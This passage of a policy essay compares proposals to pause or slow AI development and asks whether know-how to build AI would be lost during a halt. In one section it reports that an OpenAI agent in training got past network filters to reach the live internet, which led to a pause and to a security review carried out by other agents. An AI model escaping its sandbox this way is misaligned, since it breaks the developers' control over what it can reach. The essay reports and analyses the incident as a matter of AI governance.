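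Progress could also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the Transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues add that an approach other than neural networks might need far less compute, in which case limits on chips would help little.

The research ban would stop much of the practice that preserves know-how. Countries in the coalition could not let anyone fund, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The ban covers improvements, so universities could presumably still teach how a Transformer works, and engineers could still train one by approved methods. The largest permitted training run would occupy about 1,600 H100s for a week, so some people would stay in practice with medium-sized clusters. But nobody could legally teach a successor how to find better methods, and nobody would practise training models on tens of thousands of chips.

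Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret by default, as one precedent. Weapons research continued under that law because government laboratories kept using the information and passing it to new designers. The draft treaty provides no such laboratory for AI during the halt. It mentions a globally monitored AI project only as a possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

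Inspectors could enforce the ban by interviewing former AI researchers and tracking where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier AI. David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. A group that small is easier to watch, but its skills are also easier to lose. The group is only a few times as large as the group of good American bomb designers that MacKenzie and Spinardi described.

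The treaty would also ban research on better AI chips, though factories could keep making existing designs. The know-how argument's first premise, that hardware keeps improving, would then largely be false. The argument could still hold, because companies already have enough chips to train models far above the ceiling.

### Changing the chips

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint, describe a different approach, a "hardwired pause" that their research group proposed in 2026. It could last a decade or more. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that are practical only for inference. Some of these would have the design and weights of one approved model built into their circuits. Such chips already exist, but they are less attractive while new models keep replacing old ones. As production of the inference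 chips grew, owners would phase out their older chips.

The plan depends on bottlenecks in the supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and it buys their mirrors from a single German firm. The professors think controls at a few such points would provide much of the enforcement.

They mention no ban on algorithm research, but say that the length of the pause would depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient. At present, training a model well beyond the frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to hide. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a job that needs 300,000 chips today would need about five chips after ten years. Progress would probably be slower with few chips for experiments. At 35 per cent of the old pace, Tadepalli's figure for a laboratory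 short of experimental compute, the job would still need about 6,400 chips. A hardwired pause would therefore preserve more know-how than MIRI's treaty, but would become harder to enforce over time.

The professors also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for openly declared work. These would resemble stockpile stewardship, except that AI researchers could run real training jobs. How much skill a preserve maintained would depend on its size, because people working with a thousand chips would learn little about running a hundred thousand.

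This pause would not end in the situation that the know-how argument describes, because much of society's plentiful computing power would be useless for training. Companies would have to design and make training chips again, which would give engineers time to relearn their skills. The hardware overhang would also be smaller. But the professors warn that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough census of existing chips, because anyone who kept enough of them could still train AI.

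### Slowing down until 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while AI remains in heavy use. In the scenario's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, despite severe limits on AI progress and robot production.

An economy like that would employ many people who understand AI, so the knowledge of how to build it would probably survive. The risk is that the limits fail, since companies and governments would have the people, chips and models to go faster. Lifland names both Plan A and MIRI's treaty as deals worth negotiating, though MIRI's would preserve much less know-how.

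### The pauses of 2026

The pauses companies have made were much shorter. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI got past the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot, when it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

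OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without access to the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It had set AI agents to look for weaknesses in its training systems, and they found some in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engineers who spend a pause finding and repairing such faults learn more about how to run training.

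Anthropic's delay was longer but covered less of the work. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). It will extend the delay if safety has not improved enough by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

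Lifland's estimate that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days makes sense because pretraining is just one part of the work. During the delay, researchers can keep looking for better algorithms and use the chips to improve existing models through reinforcement learning. They can then apply what they have learned when pretraining starts. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another noted that the company was also moving many researchers from capability work to safety, which could slow it more than the delay.

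Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if the company keeps doing it while AI takes over AI research, delaying the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days far too short. If six more generations of Claude are enough to reach a critical level of capability, as he assumes, the waits would add up to 12 weeks at most.

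We can learn almost nothing about forgetting from these pauses, because the researchers stayed in their jobs and kept working on AI. Even if they had stopped working for six weeks and lost experience as quickly as Lockheed's factory did, they would have lost only 5 or 6 per cent of it.

The table compares the proposals and pauses. Its last column is a judgement based on which activities would continue.

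| Proposal or pause | Length | What stops | What continues | Know-how most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Possibly decades | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research on better general-purpose AI and AI chips | Use of existing models; specialised AI; smaller training runs with known methods | Finding new methods; training on very large clusters; designing chips |
| Hardwired pause | A decade or more | Production of training-capable chips | Inference; declared research in preserves | Large training runs; designing training chips |
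| Plan A | Superintelligence delayed by ten years | Unrestricted AI progress | Heavy use of AI | Little |
| OpenAI's pause | 11 days | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Security testing; work on other models | Almost none |
| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Other research | Almost none |

### Why Amodei would slow down but not stop

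In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) supports pacing, by which he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe without halting training or technical progress. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He believes they can learn far more from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it to improve alignment.

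In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, especially in medicine, and believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

These reasons do not include losing know-how. His view of current models also weakens Belrose's objection that safety researchers would have too little to study during a pause.

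His worry about authoritarian states is strongest when one country stops alone. One of StanislavKrym's readers illustrated it with rough odds. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 per cent when a rival does, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. That comparison doesn't apply if the rivals stop too, so a lot depends on whether governments could enforce a joint halt.

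Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The plan requires those companies to keep their know-how, because a country that could not resume research would have little to bargain with.

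### Why preserving know-how makes a halt harder to enforce

Scher and colleagues define "breakout time" as how long a group that breaks the treaty would need to build superintelligence. They think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the coalition dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them. They decided against dismantling them because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspectors could monitor the chips.

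A country that wanted to cheat would need both hardware and know-how, and could work on both at once. If it had no chips and needed ten years to make them, it could use that time to rebuild the know-how, which takes two to seven years, so forgetting would add little to the breakout time. Forgetting would add much more if the chips were still available, as they would be under MIRI's treaty. Even then, it is less dependable than controlling hardware, because a few people can study old papers in secret, while a chip factory is hard to hide.

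Each way of preserving know-how could also help someone break the halt. An archive of training code, logs and failed experiments would save months of work for a restarted field, and just as much for anyone cheating. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping the archive sealed and requiring several rival countries to agree before anyone opened it. Inspectors would learn some of the same things anyway. Under MIRI's treaty, they would see the code and data for every monitored training run and could ask for copies of the models.

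Running models keeps engineers in practice, and the models store know-how and can help with research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. They warned that once models could do a substantial part of AI research, a halt would have to control inference as well as training, and inference is much harder to monitor. A halt that began today might already need to control inference, given how many research tasks OpenAI's agents now complete.

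Small-scale research is hard to police because a few people can do it on ordinary computers. MIRI's proposed treaty would allow medium-sized training runs only with approved methods, so that engineers could keep some of their skill without discovering new methods. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in the engineers' code would know that someone had done forbidden research. But they would need to understand training well enough to notice it, so nobody could enforce this part of the treaty if everyone forgot how to train AI.

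Safety research also needs people who can train models. The treaty allows exceptions for safety evaluations, including some above the training ceiling. One of its suggested conditions for ending the halt is that alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems. They could hardly meet that condition if they had lost the ability to train and test models, so even a halt of several decades would have to preserve some of that know-how.

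### A short pause or a halt of decades

Supporters of a short pause have good reason to preserve nearly all the knowledge. If rebuilding it took six months, a one-year pause would become an eighteen-month delay, and a country that had paused to negotiate would be in a weaker position. To avoid this, they could stop only the largest training runs, keep research teams together on safety work, store the companies' records and allow small experiments. Evasion would be less of a concern in a short pause, because a year of better algorithms would weaken a limit on compute only about threefold.

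Someone who wants a halt of several decades would prioritize controlling hardware and also ban the search for better algorithms, because no limit on compute could remain effective through thirty years of threefold improvements. The years spent rebuilding afterwards would be a minor drawback by comparison. This person might keep a sealed archive under joint control, along with enough inspectors and safety researchers to enforce the halt and eventually end it, and let other skills lapse.

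People who never want anyone to build superintelligence might also destroy the archive. But they would still need inspectors, and they could not recall models that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than MIRI's treaty would allow, and had released the weights of many of them.
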